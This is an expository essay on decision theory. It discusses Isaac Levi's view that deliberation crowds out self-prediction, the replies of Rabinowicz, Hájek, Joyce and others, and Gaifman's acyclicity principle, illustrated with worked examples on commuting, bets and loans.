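# How a decision maker can predict its future choices and judge its past ones

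## What it means for a decision maker to police itself

People often predict and criticise each other's choices. A manager might expect a colleague to miss a deadline, and afterwards think the colleague should have started sooner. It is less clear whether people can treat their own choices the same way. Someone can say "I'll probably skip the gym tomorrow" or "I shouldn't have bought that car" much as they would about a neighbour. But it is odder to say "I'll probably buy this one" while still deciding whether to buy a car. This may be a quirk of how people talk, or it may come from a real limit on what a decision maker can believe about itself while it is deciding.

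The question belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and values. The agent may be a person, a company, a government or a machine. Much of the discussion goes back to Isaac Levi (1930–2018), a philosopher at Columbia University. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, places him in the American pragmatist tradition of Charles Peirce and John Dewey, and describes decision theory as the tool Levi applied to almost every philosophical problem he worked on. One use was what Levi called self-policing, in which an agent applies the principles of rational choice to its own attitudes and conduct to criticise and regulate them.

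### The vocabulary of choice

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to cycle to work or catch the bus. Cycling and catching the bus are her *options*, the acts she believes she can make happen by choosing them now. Arriving dry is not an option, because it depends on the weather. Levi (1989), in *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice*, compared an agent's options with the faces of a die. Someone about to toss a die assumes that it can land in any of six ways and will land in exactly one. Similarly, a deliberating agent assumes that it can make any one of several things true by choosing, and that it will make exactly one true. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, insisted that the agent must also be sure the choice would take effect. If the woman suspects a flat tyre, her option is to try to cycle, rather than to cycle.

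Her *credence* in rain is the strength of her belief that it will rain, expressed as a probability. One common way to measure a credence is by betting. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, gives the example of a bet that pays 200 if some event happens. If she is equally willing to buy or sell the bet at a price of 90, her credence in the event is 90/200, or 0.45.

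Suppose her credence in rain is 0.45, and she values a dry ride at 10, a wet ride at 0, and the bus at 6 whatever the weather. The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For cycling that is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 = 5.5, and for the bus it is 6. If her principle is to maximise expected utility, the bus is her only *admissible* option, meaning the only available option her principle does not rule out. Cycling is still available to her, but it is the wrong choice by her own principle. The utilities stand for whatever she cares about. Levi noted that they can represent moral, political or intellectual values and need not measure pleasure.

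She could also decide for every morning at once by adopting a *policy*, a rule that specifies what she does in each situation she may meet. With these values, the two options are equally good when her credence in rain is 0.4, so a sensible policy is to cycle when her credence is lower and take the bus when it is higher.

Finally, we can regard her choice from two standpoints. She takes the *first-person standpoint* when she stands in the hall wondering what to do. Her husband takes the *third-person standpoint* when he looks at the clouds, remembers her habits and guesses that she will catch the bus. She can also take the third-person standpoint towards herself, as when she tells a friend that she will almost certainly cycle on Friday.

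### Three uses of the same principles

Levi started from the idea that people use principles of rationality, such as "maximise expected utility", for quite different purposes. An economist may use this principle to explain and predict behaviour. For example, commuters switch to buses when the forecast worsens because the expected utility of cycling has dropped. An engineer may use it as a blueprint for a rational automaton, and a psychologist may similarly use it as a standard of rational health. The woman in the hall uses it to police herself. She is unsure what to do, so she checks her inclination to cycle against what she believes and values.

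Levi wrote that principles that serve as norms for self-criticism "cannot also serve as laws in explanation and prediction", nor as blueprints for automata. This is a stronger claim than saying that a principle can work well in one of these roles and badly in another.

Part of the support for this is empirical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economics as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. In *Rationality and commitment*, the opening chapter of his book *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), Levi writes that real people and institutions lack the necessary memory, computing capacity, emotional or institutional stability, and freedom from self-deceit. These limits make the principles false as laws of human behaviour,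 but they do not yet show that using a principle for self-criticism prevents it from being a law.

Levi had another argument for that. Suppose the woman regards her principle as an exceptionless law of her own conduct. She is then certain that she will choose an admissible option. She works out that the bus is the only one, so she is certain that she will take the bus. Cycling is no longer something she might do, and the principle has nothing left to rule out. Levi thought this made the principle useless for self-policing, because such a principle must sometimes permit some available options and rule out others. The argument depends on the disputed premise that an act is no longer an option for an agent who is certain of not doing it. Levi developed the argument into the wider thesis that deliberation excludes prediction.

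Levi concluded that a deliberating agent should not take it for granted that it will choose rationally. Hinzen, in *The mind we do not change*, reports that Levi called this the "smugness assumption", and objects that it is bad enough to be told that one acts irrationally without also being told never to assume otherwise. The objection has some force, but the ban is milder than it sounds. Levi asked agents only to leave the question open while they are still choosing, not to expect to choose badly. An agent already certain that it will choose rationally has no reason to check its reasoning.

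In a note to the 1989 essay, Levi imagined "rational angels", beings who satisfy every demand of rationality. An observer could explain all their behaviour from the principles of rationality alone. They would be, in effect, rational automata, and self-criticism would be "otiose" for them. Levi thought that if perfect compliance did not have this result, we would have to regard the principles as somehow defective norms. The same principle can therefore describe an angel and guide a person, because people, unlike angels, fall short of it.

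Hinzen is not persuaded that the uses must be separate, even for people. He compares principles of rationality to grammar. The rules of English grammar permit sentences of any length, but speakers get lost in long ones because their memory gives out. Linguists still treat grammar as a description of a real capacity rather than merely a norm. That capacity interacts with memory and attention, so grammar is a poor predictor of what people actually say. Principles of rationality might describe a real capacity in the same way. Hinzen also sees no good reason to exclude robots. Any differences between a person and a robot have to be found empirically, and deliberation can be described by its function in either.

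This seems right, but only up to a point. A writer can correct a draft by the same rules of grammar that help a linguist explain how the writer speaks, so a single rule can evidently both explain behavior and correct it. Levi's claim still holds in a narrower form, that an agent in the middle of a choice cannot treat a principle as a law it never breaks and also use it to check what it is about to do. If the principle describes only a tendency, with exceptions, the agent still has something to check. The same is true of an automaton that follows its blueprint imperfectly, although its designer may also worry about whether the machine would keep its own way of deciding if it could rewrite it (a property known as reflective consistency).

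### Commitment and performance

If nobody can satisfy the principles, in what sense is anybody bound by them? Levi compared beliefs and values to religious vows, which often bring obligations that only an angel could fulfil. Someone who falls short of such a vow has still taken it. Levi's general term for what the person takes on is *commitment*, which he distinguished from *performance*, or how far the person lives up to the commitment.

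*Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999) illustrates this with Jones, who believes that Bill is the father of Joe. Jones says so when asked, and if he gives a party for Bill's children, he invites Joe. He then learns that Joe is married to Sue. This commits him to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, whether or not he has put the two facts together. If he puts them together later, he fulfills that commitment, but his commitments don't change.

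Credences work the same way. Seidenfeld mentions someone who can state probabilities only to five decimal places. If rounding makes her numbers violate the laws of probability, she has an excuse, but she has still failed to meet a norm that applies to her. Similarly, the woman with the bicycle might set off on it out of habit even though her credence and values commit her to taking the bus. A decision maker needs to police herself because her credences and actions can differ in these ways from what she is committed to.

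Levi denied that rational agents are obliged to follow the principles to the letter, because they can't. In his view, they are obliged to meet their commitments when the occasion calls for it and, where they are unable to, to look for ways to become better able. Hinzen describes two forms this can take. If the agent has not realised what its commitments require, it needs what Levi called therapy, which includes training and "prosthetic devices" as well as treatment. A weather app or a note on the front door would count. If the trouble is with the commitments themselves, the agent needs inquiry, a reasoned change of mind. The woman who keeps cycling in the rain may discover that she is careless, or that she likes wet rides much more than the 0 she gave them.

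The principles do not determine which of these it is. Levi wanted them to be minimal, so they require beliefs, values and choices to fit together but do not supply the beliefs or the values. An agent that polices itself by these principles can therefore be coherent and still want terrible things. Other philosophers have wanted much more substantive principles, and Levi's book version of the 1989 essay mentions, at the extreme, the hope of deriving morality and politics from rationality itself. Even the coherence Levi requires is very demanding, because an agent with a few thousand beliefs has more consequences to keep track of than it could ever list.

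Levi argued, in a passage Hinzen quotes and accepts, that if we weaken the principles so that people can actually satisfy them, there is no natural place to stop. However weak the principles become, some situation will be complex or stressful enough that people fail to satisfy them, and the trimming will go on "until nothing of interest is left to carve out". Moreover, a person who can see the right answer to a decision problem but fails to act on it has not gained a reason to think the answer was wrong.

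Levi introduced commitments partly because people do not seem able to believe things at will, whereas they can, he thought, decide what to commit themselves to. Olsson (2006) replies in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes the agent at least somewhat more likely to carry it out. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs are just responses to outside stimulation will deny that it does. Olsson was writing about belief, but his objection applies to choice with little change. If the woman's verdict that she ought to have caught the bus had no effect on what she did on later mornings, her self-policing would be mere commentary. Whether it has such an effect is an empirical question about her, which can be answered by looking at what she did after earlier verdicts, as her husband might.

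### Two perspectives on an act

So an agent that polices itself has to look at its own conduct from outside at least some of the time, but has to choose from inside. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of how the same act can be seen in both ways. As Rabinowicz summarises it, Kant held that we can see an action as a natural event with natural causes and also from the perspective of freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagined knowing a man's character and circumstances so completely that we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse. Even then, he wrote, we could maintain that the man is free. Kant was mostly concerned with causal explanation and did not quite say that an act is unpredictable from the perspective of freedom. But Rabinowicz is tempted to add on his behalf that from this perspective one can justify an action but cannot predict it.

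Rabinowicz then separates two ways of drawing the line. In Kant's own version, any act, by anyone at any time, can be seen from either perspective. The woman can regard this morning's choice as a natural event or as a free act, and she can do the same with last week's choice, next week's, and her husband's. The alternative, which Rabinowicz calls "still somewhat Kantian in spirit", keeps the perspective of freedom mainly for the acts that an agent is deliberating about now and applies an observer's methods to everything else. Rabinowicz notes that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard reads Kant himself as leaning in this direction, since she thinks a person adopts the belief in freedom while deliberating, and that the belief primarily concerns that person's own freedom.

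Which of these two lines is right affects how far an agent can police itself in the way people judge each other. If Kant's line is right, the present choice has no special status. An agent can switch perspectives on it as it can on any other act, and the difference between oneself and other people does not matter much either. If the line separates the present choice from everything else, an agent's earlier and later selves (the same agent at other times, with the beliefs and values it has then) are on the same side as other people. Levi took this second view. According to Rabinowicz, he held that an agent can take the same predictive attitude to its own choices at other times as it takes to the choices of others. The woman may then forecast Friday's choice from the weather report and her own record, as her husband would, and the only exception is the choice she is making in the hall.

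## Can one predict a choice while making it?

Levi's slogan for the exception was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Philosophers have used it for two claims, one much stronger than the other. One, which Rabinowicz calls the *weak thesis*, is that an agent making a choice does not assign "extreme probabilities, one or zero" to its options. The *strong thesis* is that the agent does not assign them any probabilities at all. Under the weak thesis, the woman in the hall can think it 90% likely that she will catch the bus, as long as she is not certain, but under the strong thesis she cannot assign any probability to it, even a rough range.

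Levi replied in 2007 that this version of the weak thesis is false, though only for trivial reasons. A deliberating agent is certain that it will take exactly one of its options, which is already a prediction with probability 1. Also, an event with probability 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settles at one half is 0, but it is logically possible. Levi therefore reworded the weak thesis to say that a deliberating agent should regard each of its options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the option out. In his wording of the strong thesis, the agent should have no credence about which option it will take, beyond its certainty that it will take one of them. Both theses are about what an agent ought to believe about the choice it is making, and neither applies to its choices at other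 times.

The strong thesis also rules out some credences about the outcomes of a choice. Suppose the woman thinks she has a 45% chance of arriving wet if she cycles and a 5% chance if she takes the bus. If she also has a credence of 0.25 that she will arrive wet, the laws of probability fix her credence in cycling at (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.45 − 0.05), or 0.5. On the strong thesis, she therefore cannot say how likely she is to arrive wet until she has decided how to travel. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. According to the thesis, he cannot have a credence that she will worry until he has chosen. A supporter of the thesis can accept these consequences, but they are a substantial commitment.

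### Levi's bet

Levi's main argument for the strong thesis concerns the bets an agent would accept on its own choice. Suppose a student can go to a concert tonight, which is worth 5 to him, or to a film, which is worth 3. While he is deciding, a friend offers him a bet that costs 9 and pays 10 if he goes to the concert. He now has four options:

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
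| Concert | 5 + 10 − 9 = 6 | 5 |
| Film | 3 − 9 = −6 | 3 |

His best option is to take the bet and go to the concert. If the bet cost 9.90, that option would be worth 5.10, more than the 5 he would get from the concert alone. The same holds at any price below 10, and at exactly 10 he breaks even on the bet if he goes. So the most he would pay is 10, the whole prize, and by Levi's reasoning his betting rate on the concert is 10/10, or 1.

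Levi then assumed that the student's credence equals his betting rate. If so, the student is certain that he will go to the concert, and by the weak thesis the film is no longer an option for him. The same argument works whenever he prefers some options to others, so his principles of choice would have nothing to rule out, just as if he regarded them as exceptionless laws of his own conduct. Levi called this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid it, he denied that the student has any credence about which option he will take.

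In 2007 Levi stressed that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, which he had not said explicitly when he first published it. He claimed that if the student's credence about his own choice is also his fair betting rate, the principles of choice cannot help him choose. Levi did not think it incoherent for the student to have such a credence.

There are good reasons to doubt the equation in this case. Normally a person's credence determines the price at which they are indifferent between buying and selling a bet. But suppose the student sells the concert bet for 5, receiving 5 now and owing 10 if he goes to the concert. He can then go to the film and end up with 8. If he buys the bet for 5 instead, he can go to the concert and end up with 10, so he would rather buy than sell at that price. He is indifferent at a price of 6, which suggests a credence of 0.6. If the bet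 pays 100 instead of 10, he is indifferent at 51, which suggests 0.51. Because this number changes with the size of the prize, it does not measure how likely he thinks he is to go.

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had made a similar point in 1977, in a passage Rabinowicz discusses. Whether an agent accepts a bet on its own act depends on how much it stands to gain, not on the odds. In Rabinowicz's example, an agent needs a gain of more than 4 to make an act worth doing. It will take a bet that costs 10 and pays 15, but not one that costs 4 and pays 6, although the odds are the same.

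Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who gave the first systematic account of credences in 1926, defined them by the gambles an agent would choose. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why such gambles can't measure a credence about one's present choice. A bet on rain can reveal what people think about the weather because they can't make it rain, whereas a bet on one's own present act just adds a reward for doing it. On Ramsey's definition, an agent therefore has no credence about its present choice, and the strong thesis holds.

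Spohn and Levi concluded that the agent should not have such credences. Rabinowicz concluded that betting rates do not always measure credences, and I think the examples support his view. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a million-dollar bet on it would keep him up until 5 a.m. worrying. His confidence before the offer is real, even though the bet would destroy it.

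Rabinowicz also objected that Levi never considers the bet on its own. The student wants the concert and the bet together, but he may not want the bet if he has any doubt about going. If he thinks there is a 20% chance he will end up at the film, a bet that costs 9 is worth 0.8 × 10 − 9 = −1 to him. Rabinowicz compares him to a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry, who is happy to change lanes and accelerate but would not accelerate unless he was sure he would change lanes.

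Levi answered that this doubt cannot arise. Going to the concert with the bet is one of the student's options, and to regard it as an option he must be sure that it will happen if he chooses it. Only someone who is not deciding where to go can consider the bet separately, and Levi agreed that such a person can have a credence. This describes the student's four options fairly. However, being sure that a choice would take effect is different from being sure that one will make it, and Levi can infer the second from the first only by equating credences with betting rates.

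The equation also gives an absurd result when the student likes both outings equally. If each is worth 5, he would pay almost 10 for a bet on either, so the equation implies he should be certain of choosing each one. Levi agreed that this would be absurd but replied that in a tie only the bet on "concert or film" has a fixed rate. But the arithmetic for each separate bet is the same as before, so the absurdity counts against the equation.

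To reveal the student's credence without tempting him, Rabinowicz suggested a *betting commitment*, in which the student agrees to a price without knowing whether his friend will make him buy the bet or sell it. Suppose his credence that he will go to the concert is 0.7 and the bet pays 10 if he goes. At a price of 7, he expects to break even whether he buys or sells. At 8 he would lose 1 on average if he had to buy, and at 6 he would lose 1 on average if he had to sell. If he judges the commitment by its worst expected result, he will accept only at 7, which reveals his credence. But he must have no idea which side he will get, because even a hunch would give him a reason to go or to stay away. Rabinowicz admitted that this is very rare, and that the student would refuse the commitment under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty. Credences about one's present choice can therefore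 have some link to betting, but the commitment is not a practical way to measure them.

Hájek questions a different step in Levi's argument. Even if the student is certain that he will choose rationally, he may not yet know which choice is rational, and both outings remain serious possibilities for him until he works it out. Levi could reply that a student who prefers the concert and is certain of his own rationality is *committed* to being certain that he will choose the concert, even if he has not yet drawn that conclusion. But people police themselves because they fall short of their commitments. A student who has not yet drawn the conclusion still has a use for his principle, because it can help him discover that he should not go to the film.

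### Are such credences any use?

Spohn also had a simpler argument. To compare cycling with taking the bus, the woman in the hall needed her credence in rain and the value she put on each outcome, but she didn't need to know how likely she was to cycle. An agent chooses the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may", so Spohn saw no sense in attributing to the agent credences about its own acts. Levi agreed and called these credences "a useless epiphenomenon" for the purposes of deliberation.

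Rabinowicz replied that uselessness is not a reason to give up a credence one already has. Suppose the woman thought on Monday that she would probably catch the bus on Friday, and she still remembers why. Starting to deliberate on Friday gives her no evidence that she was wrong. He also thought the credence could help her decide what to think about. If cycling looks unattractive and she is unlikely to choose it, she can reasonably spend less time considering it. But if she takes this too far, she will never notice when cycling has become the better choice.

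One of his examples is Death in Damascus. A man must choose between staying in one city and fleeing to another. Death is waiting in one of them, and is good at predicting where people will go. As the man inclines towards fleeing, he becomes more confident that he will flee, and therefore that Death is waiting in the other city, which makes staying look better. But as he inclines towards staying, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting where he is, and fleeing looks better again, so his credence about his own choice keeps him from settling.

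Spohn answered, in a comment Rabinowicz prints, that deliberation is a separate subject from decision theory. But some decision theorists have extended the theory to cover it. Hájek describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which an agent deliberates by changing its credences about which option it will choose. The agent uses its initial credences to calculate expected utilities, then raises its credence in the options with a higher expected utility than its current mixture of options. It repeats this until it is virtually certain of one option.

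Such theories would not have persuaded Levi. He argued that if deliberation crowds out prediction, then any theory that assigns unconditional probabilities to an agent's own acts is unacceptable. One of his targets was Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns probabilities to acts as it does to everything else. Rabinowicz replied that one can repair Jeffrey's theory by keeping only the probabilities of outcomes *given* each act. That may well be right, but Levi cannot reject a theory for using credences about acts and also argue that such credences have no use. Spohn's argument therefore does not hold in general, though it does hold for ordinary choices like the woman's, where the likelihood of her cycling gives her no information about the weather.

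### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, Joyce (2002) agrees with Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, but rejects the strong thesis. He thinks credences about one's own decisions are necessary to explain how a decision causes an act. An agent that regards an act as under its control believes that deciding on the act will bring it about. To reach a decision, it must also come to believe that it has decided.

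These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. As the student finds more to like about the concert, he grows more confident that he will decide on it, which is part of deciding. Becoming more confident of something because one likes it is usually wishful thinking, but this belief supplies its own evidence, so his confidence matches his evidence at each stage. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. In a passage Liu and Price quote, he says a rational agent may "legitimately ignore any evidence" about what it is likely to do, and he calls this the *evidential autonomy thesis*.

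Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, while Ramsey and Levi do not. Neither Joyce nor Levi thinks the student should settle where to go by studying his record of past evenings. Liu and Price also point out that the strong thesis is trivially false of some agents if we define "agent" loosely enough. For example, a digital assistant on the student's phone might predict his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the student and his phone as a single agent, that agent has a credence about his choice while he is making it.

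They think the common ground comes from what philosophers call *transparency*. When people are asked whether they believe it is raining, they look out of the window rather than examine their own minds. Similarly, people who ask themselves "What am I going to do now?" usually answer by considering what would be best to do. In Liu and Price (2019), *Heart of DARCness*, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. The guest can only hear the second question as another request to decide, though he could treat the same question about tomorrow as a request for a forecast.

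This account of Joyce and Levi is convincing, but it works less well for Hájek and Rabinowicz, who believe that an agent can keep an ordinary credence about its choice, based on ordinary evidence, while it deliberates. Hájek points out that the agent usually has more evidence than an observer, since it knows its own inclinations as well as its past behaviour. He also finds it strange that the credence should disappear when deliberation starts, even though the agent has learned nothing at that point, and come back when deliberation ends.

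Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she has not reached a new figure yet. Unlike Miss Marple, the woman in the hall may have no new evidence. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and rely on transparency to explain it. Once the woman starts to deliberate, they say, she sets aside the question of what she is likely to do. They allow that she may keep a record of her earlier figure and that we may call it a credence, but they say it no longer plays its normal role.

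Whether it does depends on how long the deliberation lasts. Hájek imagines someone who takes a long time to choose between jobs at two universities. When a dean adds $10,000 to one offer, it is natural for her to think she is now more likely to accept it, though she has not decided. She may also have to decide this week whether to renew her lease, which requires some idea of how likely she is to move. Levi could say that she is not deliberating about the jobs while she thinks about the lease, but then the strong thesis covers only the moments when she is weighing the offers. The philosopher Howard Sobel, in another comment that Rabinowicz prints, noted that if someone interrupted us at such a moment and asked what we would do, we would find that we already had an opinion, which the question is unlikely to have created.

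Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, grants that Hájek has undermined many of the arguments for the strong thesis, but thinks he has missed why people want something like it. Drawing on work by Berislav Marušić, she describes someone who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions and is thinking about running a marathon. If she goes by that record, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Vavova compares her with a reliable athlete who has a 30% chance of getting a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but Vavova argues that the runners should view their own chances differently, because keeping up the training is up to the first runner, while the second has no control over the lottery.

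Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. A poor record still matters, for example as a sign that the runner will need help with her training. Vavova suggests that the runner might be more optimistic than the statistics, or might hold the 30% figure less firmly than she would in the lottery case, but does not work out the details. The puzzle is real, but it does not quite bear on Levi's theses. If the runner fails, it will mostly be through choices she makes on later mornings, and Levi allowed her to predict those. Today she is only choosing whether to make the resolution, and a record of broken resolutions is poor evidence about that choice.

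### Certain but still undecided

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues against even the weak thesis, which rules out only certainty. She also rejects the idea that people predict from one standpoint and decide from another. She thinks there are just two questions, with different reasons bearing on each. A tennis player who asks "Will I lose?" looks for evidence, such as her opponent's strength. If she asks "Shall I lose?", she looks for reasons to lose on purpose. The answers can interact. She might decide to throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her energy. If predicting and deciding required separate standpoints, she would have to put her prediction out of mind before she could decide.

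Hieronymi's main examples are "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they also have good reason to do. Suppose a woman's best friend tells her that she will decide to adopt a child. She trusts her friend's judgement and is confident that she will. But she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, so she still has to make up her mind. As she comes to see them that way, she does not need to suspend her belief in the prediction. If anything, she will be more impressed by how well her friend knows her.

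The argument depends on distinguishing what is *certain* from what is *impervious* to one's decisions. If someone with a genetic condition has a 30% chance of a terminal illness that nothing she does will affect, the outcome is uncertain but impervious to her decisions. In the adoption example, the woman is certain of the outcome only because she is certain of her own decision, so it still depends on her. Hájek makes the related point that a diner who is certain of ordering the red wine can still order the white.

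This is a serious objection to Levi's view that an act one is certain not to do is no longer an option, since it shows that deciding does not require an open future in his sense. Levi has a reply, because by certainty he meant something stricter than great confidence. If the woman is certain in his sense, she sees no serious possibility that she will decide against adopting. She can still go through the reasons, but not as a real test of whether to adopt, since she has already ruled out one of the results. Most people who trust a friend's prediction are not certain in this way, because they would give up the prediction if the reasons favored a different choice.

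The weak thesis is therefore more plausible as a condition on self-policing than as a condition on choice. Someone who wants to check a decision has to allow that the check might change it. Nothing similar supports the strong thesis. The woman in the hall can be 80% confident, based on her past choices, that she will catch the bus, and still compare the bus with the bicycle. Unless her choice is evidence about something else she cares about, as in Death in Damascus, this forecast gives her no reason to prefer the bus. If she concludes that she should cycle, she should revise the forecast rather than the conclusion.

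## Why past and future choices may be judged from outside

The woman in the hall can expect to catch the bus, but her expectation is not a reason for catching it. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, generalized this into a rule about reasons. He had also worked on paradoxes about truth, and he argued that some puzzles about choice go wrong in the same way. His rule helps explain why an agent may judge its past and future choices from outside, unlike the choice it is making now.

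Gaifman writes a choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A is something the agent can bring about, such as catching the bus, and R is whatever the agent counts as sufficient grounds for it. Under his *acyclicity principle*, R may refer to A but not, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A. The agent may therefore give "The bus is dry" as a reason for catching the bus, but not "I am going to choose the bus". If there are several options, the reasons may refer to any of them, but not to the agent's choosing among them.

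Gaifman allows one exception. He might go to the airport to meet a friend who would manage well without him, because he wants her to see that he chose to come. His reason refers to his own choice, but only through her belief that he made it. Gaifman calls this *signalling*. It is harmless because her belief is an effect of his action, like any other he might care about.

### Reasons that go round in a loop

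The principle is modeled on the Liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is false". To find out whether a sentence of the form "Sentence S is false" is true, we have to find out whether S is true. In the Liar, S is the sentence we started with, so we loop back to it without reaching anything that could settle whether it is true. If the sentence is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Gaifman blames the loop rather than the contradiction. "This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction, but it has the same fault, because nothing outside the sentence settles whether it is true.

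His simplest puzzle about choice is the Irrational Man. Adam can take one box containing $10, or two such boxes for $20. Mr Z, whom he trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally, which means taking one option while believing that the other would earn him more. Without the promise, Adam should obviously take both boxes. Taking one box looks irrational, so he is tempted to do it for a total of $110. But someone who takes one box because he expects $110 instead of $20 is acting rationally, so he gets no bonus and ends up with $10. If he takes both boxes as the "irrational" choice, expecting $120, he gets no bonus for the same reason and ends up with $20.

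Adam may conclude that he can't earn the bonus and settle for the $20. But if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, taking one box is irrational and so seems to earn the bonus, which returns him to the original problem. Gaifman proposes that Adam ignore the promise in his reasoning, because it depends on how he chooses rather than on what is in the boxes. Adam then compares only $20 with $10 and takes both boxes.

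The promise still makes sense to everyone else. Once Adam has chosen, Mr Z can check whether he chose irrationally. If Adam had taken one box on a whim while believing that two were worth more, he would have earned the $100, though he probably would not have expected it. An observer can therefore judge Adam's choice by a test that Adam cannot use while choosing.

Suppose instead that Mr Z pays the $100 for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it, so there is no paradox. But the bonus still gives him no extra reason to take both. If one of the boxes were locked and a locksmith charged $11 to open it, paying him would be irrational, so Adam would lose the bonus if he paid in order to earn it.

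### Cassandra's forecast

Mr Z's offer is artificial, but Gaifman's other main example is almost realistic. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then Cassandra, who has a good record of predicting how people behave, warns her that Clive will probably break his promise. Cassandra also predicts that Eve, being a good soul, will lend him the money anyway.

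Eve treats Cassandra and her own earlier self as experts, and averages their credences using weights based on their records. The table shows her credences and the expected utility of lending. Refusing has a utility of 0.

| | Value to Eve | Eve's earlier credence | Cassandra's credence | Average, Cassandra weighted 0.8 | Average, Cassandra weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
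| Clive repays only the loan | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Clive does not repay | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Expected utility of lending | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | 0.36 |

Eve starts by giving Cassandra a weight of 0.8, so lending has a negative value and she should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra was wrong about her, and Gaifman supposes that this error lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7. Lending then has a positive value, so Eve should lend. But if she lends, Cassandra was right about her, the weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should refuse.

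The loop does not depend on such finely balanced numbers. Suppose Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time over five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, and she no longer counts as an expert. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89%, and Eve should have followed her advice.

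Gaifman says that Eve cannot use Cassandra's expertise to guide her choice and also use that choice as evidence of the expertise. She should leave the forecast about herself out of her reasoning, keep the weight at 0.8 and refuse the loan. The failed forecast then counts against Cassandra the next time Eve consults her.

Cassandra's ability to judge Clive will be the same whatever Eve does. Eve's refusal would tell her something about that ability, but only later. She has no reason to act now on a record that does not exist yet, so she is not ignoring evidence.

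The same point can be put as a condition on credences. An agent that judges its choice to have no bearing on an event should have the same credence in that event whichever option it considers. Suppose Eve is 80% sure that Cassandra is a good judge of people, but would be 85% sure if she learned that she had lent the money and 70% sure if she learned that she had refused. As with the woman's chance of arriving wet, these figures imply a forecast of the choice Eve is still making, a credence of about 0.67 that she will lend. Under Gaifman's condition, she uses 80% for both options until she has decided.

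The principle forbids loops, but the agent must judge what its choice has a bearing on to know where the loops are, and this can be hard. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Although the contents are fixed before the agent chooses, Gaifman recommends taking only the closed box. He thinks that an agent who keeps seeing people get rich this way should accept that its choice has a bearing on the contents, even though it can't have caused them.

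### Choices at other times

Gaifman adds that an agent can "refer freely" to other people's choices and to its own past and future ones. He doesn't explain why, but the examples suggest an answer. A loop arises when a choice affects how good the reasons for it are. This can't happen with a choice the agent has already made. If three of Cassandra's seven successes were forecasts of Eve's own earlier loans, Eve can count them like any others, because nothing she decides about Clive will change them. She can also reason that she has usually been right about friends and should trust her judgement again.

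There is also no loop if Eve expects Clive's brother to ask for a loan next month and expects to say yes. She can take this into account when she works out how much she can spare for Clive. Next month she will choose for the reasons she has then, and her present choice can affect that one only as it affects other later events. In a passage Rabinowicz quotes, Levi therefore lets an agent estimate how likely it is to make a later choice under each option it could take now. The agent can do this without predicting which option it will take. If the later choice depends on the present one, the strong thesis would still forbid an unconditional forecast of it, as it does for other outcomes that depend on the present choice.

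Spohn took longer to reach this view. According to Rabinowicz, in 1978 he considered extending the ban to future acts, but by 1999 he was applying it only to present ones. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn explains that people predict a later intentional act by predicting the situation it will come from, including their beliefs and desires at the time. If Eve is unsure whether she will lend to Clive's brother, it is because she is unsure how much money she will have or how she will feel about the family. A friend would predict her choice in the same way. Spohn adds that people also evaluate these later situations. Someone may look forward to acquiring a taste for good wine and hate the preferences they expect to have when senile.

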